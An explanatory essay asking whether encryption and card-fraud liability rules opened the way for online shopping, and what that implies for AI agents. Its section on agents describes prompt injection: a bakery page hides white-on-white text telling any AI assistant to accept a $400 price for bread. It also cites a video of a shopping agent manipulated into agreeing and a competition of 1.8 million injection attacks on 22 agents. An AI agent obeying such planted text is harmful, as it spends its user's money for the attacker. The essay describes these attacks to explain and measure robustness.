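# Did security technologies open the way for online commerce, and what does that imply for AI agents?

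## The claim that security unlocks adoption, and how to test it

Buying something online means sending money or payment details to a stranger over a network that other people can read. Engineers, banks and legislators have responded to these risks with encryption, rules about who pays for fraud, identity checks at checkout, and sandboxes, which isolate a hostile web page or phone app from the rest of the machine. Over the same decades, online shops, web applications and smartphone apps reached billions of people. A common explanation is that people adopted these technologies because the security problem had been solved.

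The claim that security opened the way for online commerce now also appears in debates about AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that take actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, on someone's behalf. Many people who build, sell or study agents expect their adoption (how many people or firms use them, and how much they entrust to them) to wait for better defences, and they cite online shopping as the precedent. Their argument is a case of the *precondition claim*, that a technology cannot spread widely until someone solves a given security problem. A milder claim, often made alongside it, is that security speeds adoption without being necessary to it. Evidence that supports the milder claim can fall well short of establishing the precondition claim.

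### Who makes the claim

The best-known version of the claim that security unlocks adoption concerns SSL (Secure Sockets Layer), the protocol that the browser company Netscape built in the mid-1990s to encrypt traffic between a browser and a website. Popular histories tend to describe a sequence of events and leave readers to infer the cause. For example, a passage from the magazine WIRED, which the University of Illinois's Siebel School reposted as *The WIRED Guide To Online Shopping (And Digital Retail, Too)* (2018), describes the release of Netscape's browser with SSL inside and continues, "From there, e-commerce began to take off." Ristić (2025), in *The Legend of Kipp Hickman*, explicitly makes the causal claim that people already wanted to trade online but had to wait until the web was considered reasonably safe. Ristić sells books and courses on SSL's successor, which gives him reason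 both to favor this account and to know the history well.

SSL's designers give much the same account. Taher Elgamal, who led the SSL work at Netscape, wrote in Dark Reading's *User Authentication In E-Commerce* that the team designed the protocol "to enable e-commerce on the Web". In an interview with Mitra (2007), in *Serial Entrepreneur*, he traced the idea to Netscape's co-founder Jim Clark, who thought the internet was big enough for commerce but too open for it, "because everybody could see everything". When the Marconi Society honoured Elgamal and the cryptographer Paul Kocher, Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original architects, credited them with "a critical role in enabling further development and scaling of the Internet" (Marconi Society, *Taher Elgamal*).

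These people are good witnesses to what Netscape intended, but whether shoppers would have stayed away without SSL is a separate question. SSL also let customers prove who they were with digital certificates on their own machines. Fifteen years later, Elgamal wrote, no applications used this feature, and fraud ran far higher online than in physical shops. Yet SSL was carrying more than $300 billion of e-commerce a year, not counting trade between businesses. Elgamal wondered whether cost, or a fear of slowing consumers down, had kept the feature out, and still expected commerce to grow more with proper user authentication than without it. Online shopping could therefore do without at least one half of the original security design.

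The third group has something to sell. Docker, whose products help firms build and isolate agents, surveyed more than 800 developers and decision makers and concluded that security limits how fast businesses adopt agents. 40% named security as their top obstacle when building agents. However, 60% of organizations already had agents in production, though a third of those were at an early stage. Security may well be slowing those firms down, but it has not stopped them from deploying agents.

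Payment companies make the consumer version of the argument. In *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*, Forestell (2026), Visa's chief product and strategy officer, writes that trust "ultimately determines whether a new way to pay scales". The supporting evidence is a Harris Poll that Visa commissioned in May 2026, which found that 23% of US consumers trust generative AI to handle payments for them, and that the share rises to 61% if Visa secures the transaction. Visa sells that protection, and the poll records what people say about a kind of purchase most of them have never tried.

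Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login standards, says more bluntly that without agreed standards for trust and authorization, "the agentic opportunity stalls". But in the same post, Shikiar notes that the internet scaled globally on passwords, which the post describes as "fundamentally unfit for purpose". By that account, passwords led to an epidemic of stolen credentials, but the internet kept growing.

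The vendors may still be right, since Docker and Visa hear their customers' hesitations directly, but their claim needs support from people with less at stake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) presents a trusted AI ecosystem as a way to let people "embrace AI with confidence" while avoiding a backlash. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* offers something closer to evidence. It reports that agencies and firms mostly still use simple, decades-old statistical models for criminal risk prediction, insurance and child protection, and that a major reason is safety, because more complex models are harder to understand. That worry is more about unexplained error than about attackers, so it supports the claim only by analogy. By contrast, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko has long argued that society adopts useful but insecure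 systems and muddles through.

### Agents, prompt injection and robustness

Suppose a shopper asks an AI agent to order a loaf of bread, and the agent opens a bakery's web page. The seller has added a line in white letters on a white background, invisible to the shopper, telling any AI assistant that reads it to accept the price of $400 and complete the order. Because the agent's underlying model takes in the shopper's request and the web page as one stream of text, the agent may treat the seller's line as an instruction. This is *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads so that the agent serves the attacker.

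The price appears in a viral TikTok video described by Mastercard, which also sells payment services for agents. In the video, a shopping agent is manipulated into agreeing to pay $400 for a loaf of bread. Mastercard interprets this as showing that agents without constraints often optimize for agreement at the expense of the outcome.

*Robustness* here means how well an agent keeps to its user's instructions when someone is trying to subvert it. An agent that ignores the hidden line but orders forty loaves by mistake is robust in this sense, though it still fails its user. Researchers often use the word more broadly. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) defines it as remaining reliable under non-ideal conditions, which include faulty tools and noisy data as well as attackers. The survey separates robustness from safety, which is about not causing harm, and calls robustness "often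 necessary but not sufficient" for safety.

Testers usually measure robustness by the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's aim. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on a public competition in which participants sent 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks at 22 leading agents. More than 60,000 worked, a little over 3%, but nearly all the agents broke their rules for most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. Stronger agents have since replaced those tested, but it still matters here that robustness had only a limited correlation with a model's size or capability. If robustness simply came with capability, separate work on it would be unnecessary and could not change the pace of adoption much.

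### Why AI safety researchers care

Whether the precondition claim is true matters especially to people who worry about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. If poor robustness is holding agents back, a researcher who fixes it also speeds up deployment. Wider deployment brings in revenue that pays for larger models, so the systems the researcher fears arrive sooner. Researchers use the term *capabilities externalities* for the unintended ways safety work makes AI more powerful or more widely used.

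In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano responds to critics who argued that work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes AI systems more useful and profitable, and so hastens progress towards dangerous capabilities. RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that human judges rate highly. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a first step towards aligning AI with human wishes.

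Christiano responds that safety researchers' accidental contribution to AI progress should be small, since they are a small fraction of the field and are not trying to speed it up, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. His "wild guess" was that this work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also argues that holding back improvements would make people underestimate what AI can do for longer and then catch up abruptly. He considers the strategy unwise, comparing it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

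In a long exchange in the comments under the post, Christiano and a critic debated a question that online commerce also raises, whether a particular technology opened the way for adoption. The critic held that RLHF had removed a "commercialization bottleneck" by turning a language model into ChatGPT, which then set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought ordinary training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that ChatGPT drew so much attention because the public had not noticed how good the models already were. He put the delay from never releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks, and the critic put it closer to eight to sixteen.

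The critic later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, and called it "economically unviable", relying on another user's guess that Microsoft had built it without RLHF. A third commenter added that average scores on tame benchmarks are a poor guide to a product's value once hostile users have access to it. This is the best reason to think robustness could be a bottleneck even where measured quality looks adequate.

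Christiano concedes that robustness work such as adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it, will make AI systems more useful and so invite the same objection. He still considers adversarial training worth doing and tentatively judges it a net benefit. How much weight the objection deserves depends partly on how often a missing protection has actually held a technology back, which neither side settled.

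### A simple model of the decision

A crude model, made up for the purpose and not taken from any published theory, helps to keep the different forces apart. Let the value of using a technology for one transaction be

V = B − F − s·p·L

where B is the benefit and F is the friction, meaning the time, effort and failed attempts that security measures cost the user. L is the size of the loss if things go wrong, p is the chance of that loss as the user perceives it, and s is the share of the loss that the user, and not a bank or merchant, has to bear. A person uses the technology when V is above zero.

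In this invented example, an online purchase is worth $4 more to a shopper than a trip to the shop. Friction costs $0.50, the shopper fears a 1% chance of losing $300, and nobody would refund the loss.

| Situation | B | F | s·p·L | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $4.00 | $0.50 | $3.00 | $0.50 |
| Better defences halve p | $4.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| A rule caps the shopper's loss at $50 | $4.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $3.00 |
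| An extra step removes the risk but adds $4 of hassle | $4.00 | $4.50 | $0.00 | −$0.50 |

The cap on losses helps this shopper more than halving the risk does, although it stops no fraud. A merchant or bank bears the remaining $2.50 of expected loss and has to weigh it in its own calculation. With the cap, halving p is worth only $0.25 to the shopper instead of $1.50, so most of the demand for protection moves to whoever now pays for fraud. The security measure in the last row works perfectly but drives the customer away.

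Because p is a perception, a reassuring sign can raise V, and a frightening news story can lower it, without any change in actual safety. For agents, p is the chance of meeting an attack multiplied by the chance that the attack works. If one purchase in ten exposes the agent to an attack and one attack in ten succeeds, p is 1%. Halving the success rate halves p, provided attackers do not respond by trying more often.

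People also differ in B. The shopper in the table gives up once p passes about 1.2%, while someone who gains $10 from the same purchase continues until p exceeds 3%. The precondition claim requires nearly everyone to expect a net loss without the protection. If a sizeable minority expects a net gain, use begins anyway and the protection only extends it to more people.

Firms face a harder version of the decision, because the damage an agent can do grows with the authority they give it. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d), with profit

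(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)]·λαθ − d

Here θ is the AI's capability, μ the firm's readiness to use it and λ the severity of a breach. The first two terms are the productivity gain minus the rising cost of reorganizing work. The fraction is the chance of a breach, which grows with deployment and shrinks with security spending. The damage from a breach is λαθ, which grows with capability because more capable systems get wider access.

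The firm's best choice is α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), as long as λθ is above 1 and the answer is positive. With λ = 4 and μ = 4, again invented values, the firm deploys 2 units at capability 1 but only 1 unit at capability 4, and returns to 2 only at capability 9. Better AI can therefore lead a careful firm to use less of it for a while, which Choi calls a deployment paradox. The result assumes that capability and access rise together. Where a firm can give an agent only the access each task needs, the paradox weakens or disappears. Choi doesn't estimate how many firms are in this position, but the formal argument gives a reason why security might limit the use of capable agents more than it ever limited online shops.

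### Four tests and two traps

Historical cases cannot reveal anyone's B or p. They can show dates, comparisons and rules, and four tests make use of them.

The easiest test to run is whether the protection came before use rose, but its result is also the easiest to over-interpret. If use took off first, the protection was not a precondition in that case. If the protection came first, it may have been a precondition, but every other explanation that fits the dates also remains possible.

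One test of the claim is whether use grew faster where the protection was present. Countries, merchants and platforms often adopt a security measure at different times, so their growth can be compared. But firms that expect growth are also the most likely to invest in security, so the comparison is most informative when something outside the firms' control, such as a law with a start date, decides who gets the protection.

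The most direct test of whether a protection was necessary for adoption is whether use stalled without it. In one small example, Elgamal's customer certificates went unused while sales climbed.

One test is whether those who controlled access required the protection. A bank, card network, browser maker or app store can refuse to carry a product that lacks it, which makes the protection necessary in practice even if users would have gone without it. Clark's decision that Netscape would not build a commerce business on an open network is a mild case. Such a rule suggests that somebody with money at stake believed in the risk, though they may have been mistaken or may have wanted control.

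Survivorship bias is the first of two problems that affect all four tests. Technologies that failed for lack of security leave few traces, because historians rarely study a payment scheme that scared off its early customers. A list of insecure successes, such as email, is therefore weaker evidence against the claim than it seems, since nobody knows how many insecure technologies failed. The bias can also make security look more important than it was. Successful technologies attract thieves and earn the money to pay for defences, so almost all the large ones have elaborate security by the time anyone studies them, whether or not it helped them grow.

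The other difficulty is that several causes usually change at once. The History of the Web's *Three Attempts at Making Payments Secure* dates the opening of the internet to commercial traffic to 1993 and describes three rival systems for securing online commerce that launched less than a year later, in August 1994. Online sales could hardly have risen much before encryption arrived, because rules had restricted selling until shortly before then. The Computer History Museum credits Netscape's spectacular stock market debut and the success of Amazon and eBay with winning over mainstream business. Growth in the late 1990s followed all of these developments, so comparing dates alone cannot separate their effects.

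## SSL encryption and the first online shops

In 1994 Netscape was giving away its web browser and hoping to sell server software to online shops, so it needed such shops to exist. Columbia University's *TLS*, a set of course slides on the protocol that succeeded SSL, presents encryption as the obvious way to reassure shoppers. Deciding where to put the encryption was harder. Netscape settled on SSL because it could not use three stronger designs.

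### The designs Netscape could not ship

The most thorough option was to encrypt all packets, the small units into which computers divide internet traffic. This covers everything sent or received by any program on a machine. But the code usually has to go into the operating system, and the vendors whose systems ran corporate servers had no incentive to cooperate with a small, unknown start-up. Encrypting one level up, inside TCP (the software that turns loose packets into a reliable connection), met the same obstacle, because TCP is also part of the operating system and outsiders had no standard way to plug into it. Home computers were a bigger problem, because Windows 3.1 did not even include TCP.

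Another design would have protected the purchase itself. The shopper's computer would attach a digital signature to an order listing the goods, giving the shop strong evidence to show a judge if the customer later denied buying them. According to the Columbia slides, this was in a strong sense the best possible answer. However, a shop could collect its money promptly only if a bank had linked the customer's signature to a card account. Netscape was not a bank, banks did not understand online commerce, and merchants had no system for turning signatures into payments. Card networks later tried the idea under the name SET, with little success.

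Netscape controlled both the browser and the server, so it put the encryption there, above TCP. A shop received an ordinary card number and processed it as it would a telephone order. The Columbia slides rate SSL as architecturally the worst of the options, "with exactly one advantage: it was doable". Online shopping then grew on that design for decades. If commerce needed security at all, it evidently needed much less than engineers wanted to provide.

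### A connection, step by step

When a web address begins with *https*, the browser sets up an SSL connection and runs ordinary web traffic, known as HTTP, inside it. In the form most shops used in the 1990s, the two computers go through these steps:

1. The browser sends a greeting that contains a random number and a list of the encryption methods it can handle. The server picks a method and replies with a random number of its own.
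2. The server sends its certificate, a file that ties the shop's web address to a public key. A company called a certificate authority has signed the file, and the browser checks the signature against a list of authorities that came with the browser.
3. The browser makes up a secret number, scrambles it with the shop's public key and sends it. Only the shop holds the matching private key, so only the shop can recover the secret.
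4. Both computers put the secret and the two random numbers through the same formula and arrive at the same session keys.
5. From then on, each side encrypts everything it sends with a session key and adds a check code that exposes tampering.

Browsers usually scrambled the secret with RSA, a method that uses remainders after division. Suppose the shop's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the browser has to send the secret 4. It computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The shop's private key is 7, and 31⁷ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original secret. An eavesdropper sees 33, 3 and 31 but needs the 7, and finding it means splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are too big to split in practice.

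This arithmetic was slow on the computers of 1994, so SSL uses it only to agree on keys and encrypts the traffic with a much faster cipher. Browsers at the time also closed the connection after every download, so the designers let both sides store their keys and resume a session without repeating the slow arithmetic.

With RSA key exchange, an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic for years, steal the shop's private key and then read all of it. *Forward secrecy*, an optional extra in early versions, prevents this by using secret numbers that both sides delete afterwards. In a simplified example, the two computers openly agree on the numbers 2 and 11. The browser picks 3 as its secret and sends the remainder of 2³ divided by 11, which is 8. The server picks 4 and sends the remainder of 2⁴ divided by 11, which is 5. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret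 and divides by 11. Both get a remainder of 4, since 5³ and 8⁴ leave the same remainder, and they use it as their shared key. Once they delete their secrets and the shared key, a thief who breaks in later can't find anything that would decrypt the old traffic.

### What the encryption covers

SSL stops people on the network from reading or altering a card number on its way to the shop, and the certificate makes it hard to impersonate the shop's web address. Once the number arrives, the shop decrypts it and can store it however it likes. Jarupunphol and Mitchell's *Consumer risk perceptions in e-commerce* reported that most known cases of internet card fraud came from weaknesses in merchants' servers. It cited a survey by the internet monitoring firm Netcraft, which found that one in ten e-commerce sites running Microsoft's web server with SSL had a trapdoor that let an attacker monitor the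 system. Yet shoppers worried most about thieves intercepting the number in transit, which SSL had largely prevented.

The shop also doesn't know who is buying. Anyone with a stolen card number can use it over an encrypted connection, because the customer certificates that Elgamal's team designed went unused. A shop's certificate shows that the shop controls its web address, but not that the shop is honest or will keep the buyer's records private.

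A newspaper story about the first encrypted sale promised shopping "in total privacy". A reader replied in *Re: Attention Shoppers* (1994), posted to the Cypherpunks mailing list, where programmers discussed cryptography and politics. The reader objected that the encryption protected only the card number, and that the vendor and the bank could still record what people bought and sell the records.

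### Shops that opened without it

On 11 August 1994, Phil Brandenberger of Philadelphia bought a Sting CD for $12.48 plus shipping from NetMarket, an online mall that a few recent graduates ran from a house in Nashua, New Hampshire. Lewis (1994) reported in the New York Times article *Attention Shoppers* that the purchase was apparently the first retail sale on the internet to use a readily available form of powerful encryption. NetMarket had built the encryption program PGP into a web browser for Unix workstations. Few people owned such machines, and downloading PGP took technical skill.

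In 1994, Lewis wrote that experts had long regarded such security as "a necessary first step" before commerce could become common online. The same article mentions that NetMarket had already been selling CDs, flowers and books for several months without encryption. The first secure purchase is better remembered than those earlier sales, although Techdirt's *Error 402*, a recent history of making money on the web, mentions them.

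Shops were also selling online outside NetMarket. *Electronic Commerce Resources*, a page of notes that the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, kept in August 1994, includes a directory called the Internet Mall that listed 220 shops and was growing by dozens a month. One service let shops take orders through a web form and emailed the orders to the shop owners. NetMarket, which offered encryption, had signed up only a florist and a CD seller. The page also includes an unsourced remark, ending "It's a non-issue", that fewer than 1% of customers of CommerceNet, an industry group trying to set standards for online trade, encrypted their card numbers.

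These shops were tiny, and nobody recorded what they sold. Larger companies seem to have been more cautious. CommerceNet's director, Cathy Medich, told Lewis that most companies wanted security before committing heavily to electronic commerce. Lewis also found many people and businesses reluctant to send card numbers over the network. Encryption may well have done more to bring in big retailers than to persuade the first enthusiasts, who bought without it.

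### The breaks of 1995

Netscape never released the first version of SSL. According to *The Netscape SSL Break and its Implications*, an essay posted to the Cypherpunks list, someone broke it within ten minutes of its unveiling. Netscape released SSL 2.0 in 1995. Because the company gave away the most popular browser, SSL soon became the standard, ahead of a similar protocol from Microsoft. Shoppers didn't have to install or learn anything. In the model above, SSL added almost no friction, whereas PGP had shut out most of NetMarket's potential customers.

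In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney sent an order with a fake name and fake card details to Netscape's server, recorded the encrypted traffic and challenged others to read it. Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, did so a month later, about two hours after another team. Sandberg (1995) explained in the Wall Street Journal article *French Hacker Cracks Netscape Code, Shrugging Off U.S. Encryption Scheme* that the message used the weaker encryption that US export rules required for the foreign version of the browser.

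Keys in the export version were only 40 bits long, which allows 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys, so a patient attacker can try them all. According to Netscape's response, which Shank (1995) sent to the press in *Netscape security*, Doligez needed 120 workstations and two supercomputers for eight days to read one message. A longer copy of the response, Netscape's *key challenge*, puts the work at 64 MIPS-years, or 64 years on a computer that executes a million instructions a second. The US version used 128-bit keys, and trying all of those would take 2⁸⁸ times as long. Even against the weaker version, a thief would have needed a great deal of computing to get a single card number.

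The next break was more serious because it also affected the US version. In *Randomness and the Netscape Browser*, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, doctoral students at Berkeley, explained how the browser generated its secret numbers. The browser used the time of day and two identification numbers that anyone sharing the computer could look up. An attacker who had those numbers and knew the second in which a connection began had to try only about a million possibilities, one for each microsecond, which took a single workstation less than a minute. Netscape quickly fixed the random numbers. In 1996 it replaced SSL 2.0 with SSL 3.0, which repaired flaws in the protocol itself, including one that let an attacker alter the opening messages so that both sides used weaker encryption than they supported.

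The press took the breaks seriously. In *Netscape security encryption is cracked*, Garfinkel called the August result a chilling thought for companies hoping to do business online. Investors were calmer. The day after Doligez's announcement, Jim Gillogly (1995) noted in the mailing-list thread *SSL challenge – broken!* that Netscape's shares were holding steady, a point and a half above their opening price.

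A share price is poor evidence of how shoppers behaved, and nobody published monthly online sales in 1995, so a brief dip could have gone unnoticed. Later annual estimates show no lasting damage. The research firm Jupiter Communications put US online shopping at about $707 million in 1996, excluding cars and property. ClickZ's *Online Sales Account for 1 Percent of Retail Sales* gives official estimates of $7.7 billion for 1998 and $17.3 billion for 1999. The methods differ, so the exact growth rate between 1996 and 1998 is unreliable, but sales clearly kept rising after people had publicly broken the encryption twice.

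### What shoppers feared, and whether they bought anyway

Surveys from the late 1990s recorded widespread fear of buying online. *Building Consumer Trust Online* (Hoffman, Novak and Peralta, 1999) combined a Nielsen sample of 1,555 web users from spring 1997, representing about 45 million Americans, with 14,014 responses to a survey by Georgia Tech's Graphics, Visualization and Usability Center (GVU), whose self-selected respondents were more experienced than most web users. Only 10% of American web users had ever bought anything online. The paper attributed this to a lack of trust, and found that people with stronger security concerns rated themselves less likely to buy.

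Much of that mistrust was about things encryption can't fix. In the same data, over 80% of web users did not want sites to resell their personal information. Internet News' *Consumers to E-Tailers* (1999) reported on a survey of 4,523 online consumers. Of the 1,944 who had never bought online, 69.4% said an assurance of privacy would change their minds, and 65% said bigger discounts would.

GVU's surveys asked people whether security was a main reason for not buying on the web. Average agreement on a five-point scale fell from 3.56 in autumn 1995, shortly after the two breaks, to 3.39 in the sixth survey in 1996, according to Georgia Tech's *Security Bulleted List*. Whatever alarm the breaks caused was therefore already easing a year later. GVU's *Opinions on Providing Credit Card Information* (1998) tabulates answers from 1,141 people surveyed in April 1998. About a third agreed that giving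 card details was the single most important reason they didn't buy more on the web, and 55% disagreed. Most (76%) said they would be more willing to give their card details to a well-known and reliable vendor.

Bellman, Lohse and Johnson (1999), in *Predictors of Online Buying Behavior*, tested whether these stated fears matched behavior. They surveyed 10,180 web users, mostly American, from a panel at the Wharton business school, and 42.9% had never bought online. They fitted a statistical model to half the panel and checked its predictions on the other half.

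The model correctly classified people as buyers or non-buyers 66% of the time, compared with 57% for guessing that everyone had bought. Looking up product information online, having used the internet for years, getting a lot of email and living in a household short of time all predicted buying. Nearly half the panel said a site's use of encryption was an important consideration when sending it personal information, but concern about security and privacy did not predict who bought or how much they spent.

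This result is limited because the panel members were volunteers who were already online and reported their own behavior. More importantly, most sizable shops used SSL by 1998, so the panel data could show that worried people bought as readily as relaxed ones when encryption was common, but not what either group would have done without it.

Jarupunphol and Mitchell cite the 42.9% of the panel who had never bought online to demonstrate consumer fears, although Bellman and colleagues had tested that explanation and found no support for it.

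Forrester Research figures are the clearest sign that shoppers' confidence can grow without a matching change in security. *Online Credit Card Security Fears Waning, But Still a Factor*, in E-Commerce Times, reports that the share of online households that felt safe using a credit card on the internet rose from 15% in 1998 to 53% in July 1999. The SSL protocol barely changed in that time. SSL 3.0 dated from 1996, and TLS 1.0, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 1999, was a close variant of it.

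Forrester's samples differed, however. It interviewed 120,000 households in early 1998 and 95,000 in early 1999, but the July survey covered 10,000 households that were already online. Chance alone would shift results from samples this large by only about a percentage point, but a change in who answered could shift them by much more, so the direction of the reported change is more reliable than its size.

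Forrester found that people grew more comfortable the longer they had been online, while Hoffman and her colleagues found that security and privacy objections grew with experience. The findings are compatible because Hoffman and her colleagues looked only at people who had never bought online and never planned to. As people gain experience, those with mild doubts start buying and leave this group, so the people who remain are those with firm objections.

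SSL may still deserve some of the credit for the rise in confidence. If encryption kept interception rare, people would gradually have noticed that friends who shopped online were not losing money, and so would have felt reassured only years after the protection was in place. Of Forrester's sceptics, 75% said they would feel more comfortable if they knew a site used a secure server. Most serious shops already had one, so the protection had not yet lowered the risk these people perceived.

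### Twenty-seven years of sales figures

The US government began counting online sales in the last quarter of 1999. Its survey of more than 12,000 retail firms put them at $5.3 billion, or 0.64% of all retail sales, according to E-Commerce Times' *U.S. Releases First National Online Sales Figures*. The count left out travel, ticket agencies and stockbrokers, which were among the web's early successes. President Clinton called the estimate a historical landmark in his *Statement on the First Estimate of E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2000). If Forrester is right, more than half of online households felt safe using their cards by then, yet more than 99% of retail spending still took place offline.

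| Quarter | Online share of US retail sales | Web encryption at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 1999 | 0.6% | TLS 1.0 is new, and shops encrypt their checkouts |
| Q1 2010 | 4.2% | Most sites still encrypt only logins and checkouts |
| Q3 2015 | 7.2% | Let's Encrypt issues its first free certificate |
| Q1 2020 | 11.9% | Browsers load about four-fifths of pages over HTTPS |
| Q2 2020 | 16.3% | Little change in one quarter |
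| Q2 2026 | 17.1% | HTTPS is the norm |

The shares up to 2020 come from FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), which republishes the Census Bureau's series. The bureau first put the mid-2020 peak at 16.1% and has since revised it upwards. The 2026 figure comes from the bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026). Online sales then rose to $347.3 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Online Retail Sales Hit $347.3 Billion as Q3 Growth Slows* (2026). PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) puts that at nearly 18 cents of every retail dollar.

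From late 1999 to late 2019, the online share of retail sales grew by about 15% a year, with no sudden jump to match any change in encryption. The one sharp break came in the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic closed shops and the online share rose by 4.4 percentage points, more than it had gained in its first eleven years. Encryption was no better in June 2020 than in March, but many people bought more from home because shopping in person had become harder.

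### Encrypting the rest of the web

For most of this period, shops used HTTPS for logins and checkouts and left other pages unencrypted. Certificates cost money, administrators had to install and renew them by hand, and encryption put extra load on servers. Many sites encrypted the password but not the cookie, the small file that keeps a user logged in. In 2010, a browser add-on called Firesheep let anyone on a shared Wi-Fi network copy other people's cookies and take over their accounts. Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance in 2013 gave large websites another reason to encrypt everything.

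Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority whose backers included Mozilla, lowered the cost by issuing free certificates automatically. It issued its first certificate in September 2015 and opened to the public that December. A program on the website's server requests a certificate and places a file on the site as instructed. Let's Encrypt fetches the file to confirm that the applicant controls the address. The program then installs the certificate and renews it every few months. Mozilla's browser, Firefox, loaded about 40% of pages over HTTPS at the end of 2015 and about 80% by early 2020.

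Online shopping was well established before encryption became more widespread, with a share of retail sales twelve times that of late 1999. That share grew by about 12% a year from Let's Encrypt's first certificate until the pandemic, slightly faster than the 10% a year of the previous four and a half years. Wider encryption is unlikely to be the cause, since shops had been encrypting the pages where people typed in card numbers all along.

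### SSL on the four tests

Small shops were trading online before any encryption was in use, so SSL was not a strict precondition for online commerce. Nearly all the growth came after Netscape built SSL into its browser, but the same years also brought cheaper internet access, better browsers and large retailers. If SSL had any effect, it was on how far and how fast online shopping spread.

Netscape gave SSL to everyone at once, so there are no places without it to use as a comparison. The closest substitute is customers outside the United States whose browsers had only 40-bit keys. In the Wharton panel, European members spent a median of $240 a year online, against $200 for Americans and $160 for Asians. These figures don't suggest that weaker encryption held Europeans back, but the panel included only 415 Europeans, and few shoppers would have known how long their browser's keys were.

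Nobody can point to a stall in online commerce either, because shoppers who distrusted the web had other ways to pay. In GVU's 1996 survey, people rated their likelihood of ordering by toll-free call at 3.6 out of 5, by secure online connection at 3.5, and by emailing a card number at only 1.9. This is some of the best survey evidence in SSL's favor, since it shows that shoppers wanted some protection for their card numbers, but it also shows that they could browse on the web and pay by phone. First Virtual, one of the rival payment systems of 1994, kept card numbers off the internet. Without SSL, online shops might have relied on such methods for longer and lost the customers who found them tedious.

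The companies that controlled access came to insist on encryption, though some were late. Netscape built it in from the start, and Medich's large companies wanted it before they committed money. In December 2004, when online sales had already passed 2% of American retail, the card networks introduced a joint security standard that requires merchants to encrypt card numbers sent over public networks. Google's Chrome browser began labelling every unencrypted page "not secure" in 2018, when the share was close to 10%.

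## Card liability limits, payment intermediaries and escrow

Shoppers who entered card numbers on websites in the 1990s risked less money than most of them feared, because the law and card companies' rules made someone else pay for nearly all fraud. According to this rival account of online commerce, buyers came mainly because a stolen card number would cost them little or nothing, with encryption as a secondary reassurance. Banks and legislators had settled *liability* (who pays when fraud succeeds) for telephone card orders about twenty years before the first online shops.

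### The $50 cap and zero liability

In October 1970, Congress limited a US cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, in the same amendments that stopped companies from mailing people credit cards they had not asked for. The cardholder is liable for even that amount only if the card issuer has met conditions such as giving notice of the rule. Writers often credit the limit to the Fair Credit Billing Act, but that law, part of *Public Law 93-495*, passed in 1974 and added a procedure for correcting billing errors. Cardholders can also withhold payment from the issuer, within limits, when a merchant will not fix a problem with the goods.

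US credit card holders have even better protection for online purchases. An issuer can charge the $50 only if it has provided some way to identify the person using the card, such as a signature, and a card number typed into a web page does not identify the user. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, therefore states in *Comment for 1026.12* that the cardholder owes nothing when a thief orders goods by telephone or over the internet with card details alone. Debit card holders have weaker rights. The payments lawyer Douglass explains in *An examination of the fraud liability shift in consumer card-based payment systems* that their maximum liability rises from $50 to $500 if they wait more than two business days to report a lost card, and that they can face unlimited losses if they leave a fraudulent charge on a statement unreported for more than 60 days.

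Card companies later turned this protection into a selling point. American Express announced a guarantee for online purchases in 1998, and First USA, Visa's largest issuer, dropped the $50 charge for online fraud at about the same time. Visa removed the charge for all transactions on all its cards from 1 April 2000, according to American Banker's *Visa Shores Up Web Position, Ends Fees on Theft of Card Numbers*. MasterCard had no plans to do the same at the time. Experts told the newspaper that Visa's change would affect perceptions more than practice, since banks rarely collected the money.

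These promises came too late to explain why people started shopping online, since US online sales had already reached $17.3 billion in 1999. They may have reassured the more cautious shoppers who came later.

### How a chargeback reaches the merchant

When a customer pays in person, the card issuer normally absorbs any fraud, provided the shop followed the rules. The security engineer Ross Anderson traces the different treatment of *card-not-present payments*, where the merchant never handles the card, to the 1970s, when mail and telephone ordering spread and anyone could use a number from a discarded receipt. *Protecting E-Commerce Systems* (Anderson, 2001) describes how banks responded, most importantly by making the merchant carry the full risk of a dispute. They also treated the expiry date as a kind of password, charged merchants more and told them to deliver only to the cardholder's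 address.

The tool for this is the *chargeback*, the reversal of a card payment, which takes the money back from the merchant:

1. The cardholder notices an unfamiliar charge and tells the bank that issued the card.
2. The issuing bank credits the cardholder and reclaims the money, through the card network, from the merchant's bank.
3. The merchant's bank takes the full amount out of the merchant's account and adds a fee. E-Commerce Times' *Credit Card Fraud Crippling Online Merchants* put the fee at $15.
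4. The merchant can contest the claim, but according to Douglass usually wins only after checking the billing address, shipping to that address and keeping proof of delivery.

A merchant that suffers too many chargebacks also faces fines from the card network, and its bank may stop processing its card payments.

British rules were similar. Bohm, Brown and Gladman (2000) explain in *Electronic Commerce* that cardholders were liable for at most £50 when someone misused a lost card, and that banks reclaimed disputed remote payments from the merchant. They conclude that SSL did not materially reduce the merchant's risk, since it does not show who is typing the card number.

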